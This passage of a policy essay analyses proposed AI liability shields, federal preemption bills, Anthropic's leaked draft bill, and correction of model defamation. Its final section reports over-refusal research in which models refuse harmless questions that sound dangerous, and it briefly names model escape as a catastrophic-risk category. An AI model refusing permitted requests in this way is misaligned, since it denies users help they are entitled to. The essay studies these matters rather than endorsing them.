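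Oddly, the threshold can shield a developer from negligence claims because more people were hurt. Suppose a carelessly tested model helps someone make a chemical weapon that seriously injures 99 people and causes little property damage. All 99 can sue the developer for negligence. If the weapon seriously injures one more person, none of the 100 can, provided the developer has published its documents and was not reckless.

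*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

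A better argument for limiting liability in a catastrophe is that no company could pay for all the damage. But that supports a cap on damages backed by compulsory insurance, not a rule that leaves victims with nothing. The bill's threshold is also far below what a large technology company can pay. Meta agreed to pay the states more than twelve times the threshold over social media.

Illinois's SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, when the deadline for action expired (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Lawmakers instead passed SB 315, which requires frontier developers to disclose their safety practices and undergo audits.

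| Proposal | What the developer must do | What it gains | What victims can still sue for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Publish and update its documents | Immunity for errors in professional use | Recklessness, fraud; the professional's own negligence | Introduced in 2025; not enacted |
| SB 813, first version | Obtain a private certificate | Complete defence for injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct | Replaced |
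| SB 813, final version | Nothing; audits are voluntary | Evidence of care | Everything they could before | Signed in September 2026 |
| SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol and test results | Immunity for critical harm | Intentional or reckless harm; smaller disasters | Stalled in May 2026 |

### When federal law replaces state law

Congress can also shield developers by overriding state law, without using the word "immunity". Most claims by people harmed by AI depend on state law. If Congress overrides that law without creating a federal right to sue to replace it, victims lose their claims even if the government can still fine the company. A federal securities statute overrode the investors' state claims in *Bouck* in much the same way.

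The most detailed recent proposal for such an override is the *Great American AI Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Large frontier developers would have to publish plans for controlling catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and hire licensed auditors. In exchange, the draft would override state laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Federal and state attorneys general would enforce the duties, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

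Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who joined in releasing the draft, said it would prevent "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) states that the draft preserves common-law remedies, including product liability, and state laws on how businesses deploy and use AI. Both of the furniture shop's victims could therefore still sue. But the draft makes the auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they audited, though an auditor that approved a dangerous model could lose its licence.

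People disagree about how far the override reaches. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. Bullock expects judges to look at what a state law does as well as what it says. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, a child-safety law written to regulate chatbot operators might be overridden if the only realistic way to obey it is to train the model differently.

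This matters to families because some of those laws let them sue for a violation. Without such a law, they would have to prove negligence, which is harder. California's SB 243 looks fairly safe, since an operator can provide the break reminders and crisis referrals the law requires without changing the model's training.

On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the draft, with Trahan among the cosponsors (the bill is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It seems to answer part of Bullock's objection. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) reports that it would override state laws on frontier AI but expressly spare child-safety laws. By 17 September, no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House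 floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The three-year limit in the June draft is worth copying because when a shield expires, its supporters have to persuade Congress that it worked. Section 230 had no expiry date, so its critics have had to win a majority for every change.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), the bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

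The protection that angered critics concerns orders to stop a model, not damages. The Commerce Department could block a model only by convincing a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control, and threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Hashim adds that state legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

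A court order that stops the model beforehand is more useful than a right to damages afterwards if the disaster would be too large for any company to pay for. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get such an order. He also objects that the judge would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving it available. Bullock criticises the lack of licences for evaluators because he expects they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

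Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. Bullock recounts that in June 2026 the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The company did not get a hearing first. A court could protect developers from such arbitrary orders. But that doesn't explain why the draft should also restrict state courts, which are independent of the federal government, or why the judge should receive a list of harms on only one side.

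Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording of the override was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

### Notice and takedown for a model

None of these proposals would require a developer to correct a falsehood after a complaint, as a host must do under the EU's Digital Services Act. Such a condition could be hard to meet, though it sounds attractive for defamation, because a model contains no separate post to delete. The contractor's name and the word "fraud" may be linked through millions of numerical parameters that also affect other answers.

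One way the laboratory can respond to his complaint is to filter the output, so that the system stops whenever it is about to write his name near a word such as "convicted". This is quick, but the accusation may return in other words, for instance if a customer asks about "the carpenter on Mill Street". Blocking his name altogether would also stop accurate answers and affect everyone who shares the name. Ars Technica reported in December 2024 that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it had to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery.

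The laboratory could instead give the system a correct source to consult before it answers, which works only if the system consults it. It could also train the false association away, which covers more wordings but costs more and may damage related knowledge. That correction would have to carry over to the next version of the model, and it wouldn't reach existing copies of an open-weight model.

A sensible rule would therefore depend on results as well as effort. Suppose the laboratory writes 1,000 different questions about the contractor. Before the correction, 300 of the answers accuse him of fraud, and afterwards five do. If 2,000 people ask similar questions over the next year, about ten will still read the accusation. Removing the shield after a single repetition would make the developer close to strictly liable, but the developer would have little reason to fix anything if it could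 keep the shield merely by answering the contractor's email. The law could instead require the developer to test the correction, keep the results and repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

False complaints are a harder problem for AI developers than for platforms. A user whose video disappears can object, but when a model stops mentioning something, no author learns of it and readers don't know what is missing. Had chatbots existed when it sued Prodigy, the brokerage Stratton Oakmont could have used false complaints to keep them from warning investors about it. A correction system would need at least to require evidence, penalize knowingly false complaints and keep a public record of what companies had suppressed.

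Even a good notice system would protect the contractor only after he complained, and he might lose a year's work before he learned what the assistant was telling customers. Notice works even less well for physical injuries, because the first dangerous answer about cleaning products can be the one that hurts somebody. A shield that depended on notice would excuse the developer for answers given before anyone complained, so it should at most limit damages for defamation and should not apply to claims over physical injuries.

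### Would liability make models refuse lawful requests?

Many proposals for a shield stem from a fear of collateral censorship. A developer worried about lawsuits might train its model to refuse any question that carried a small legal risk.

AI companies do have stronger reasons to answer questions than platforms have to keep doubtful posts, because a chatbot that keeps refusing reasonable questions is a worse product and can lose subscribers to competitors. The chatbot can also answer with a warning instead of refusing, such as telling the customer with the stained table not to mix the two products. Companies are most tempted to refuse when they can't check the facts and would lose few customers by refusing, as with accusations against private individuals.

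Researchers measure *over-refusal* by asking models harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. In XSTest, a set of 250 such prompts from 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent outright. Without the standing instructions Meta supplied with it, the model refused 14 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4 refused about 6 per cent. In OR-Bench (2024), a much larger test, Justin Cui and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

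These models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The gap between the two versions of Llama 2 is more useful because it shows that a developer can greatly change the refusal rate with a few sentences of instructions. A company that became worried about lawsuits could make its model more cautious within a day.

Neither test shows that legal risk caused the refusals. The researchers compared models, not liability rules, and a company may make its model cautious to avoid bad publicity or prevent harm. The block on Brian Hood's name is closer to direct evidence, since he had threatened to sue, but it is one case and concerns defamation.

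Researchers may soon be able to run a better test, because the EU's new product liability rules apply to AI systems that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Researchers could ask the European and American versions of each chatbot the same harmless questions about health and household chemicals before and after that date, much as Lerner and Rafert compared investment on the two continents. If refusals rose only in Europe, liability would be a likely cause, though they would have to rule out the EU's other new AI rules. The comparison would miss the effect if a company used the same cautious model everywhere.
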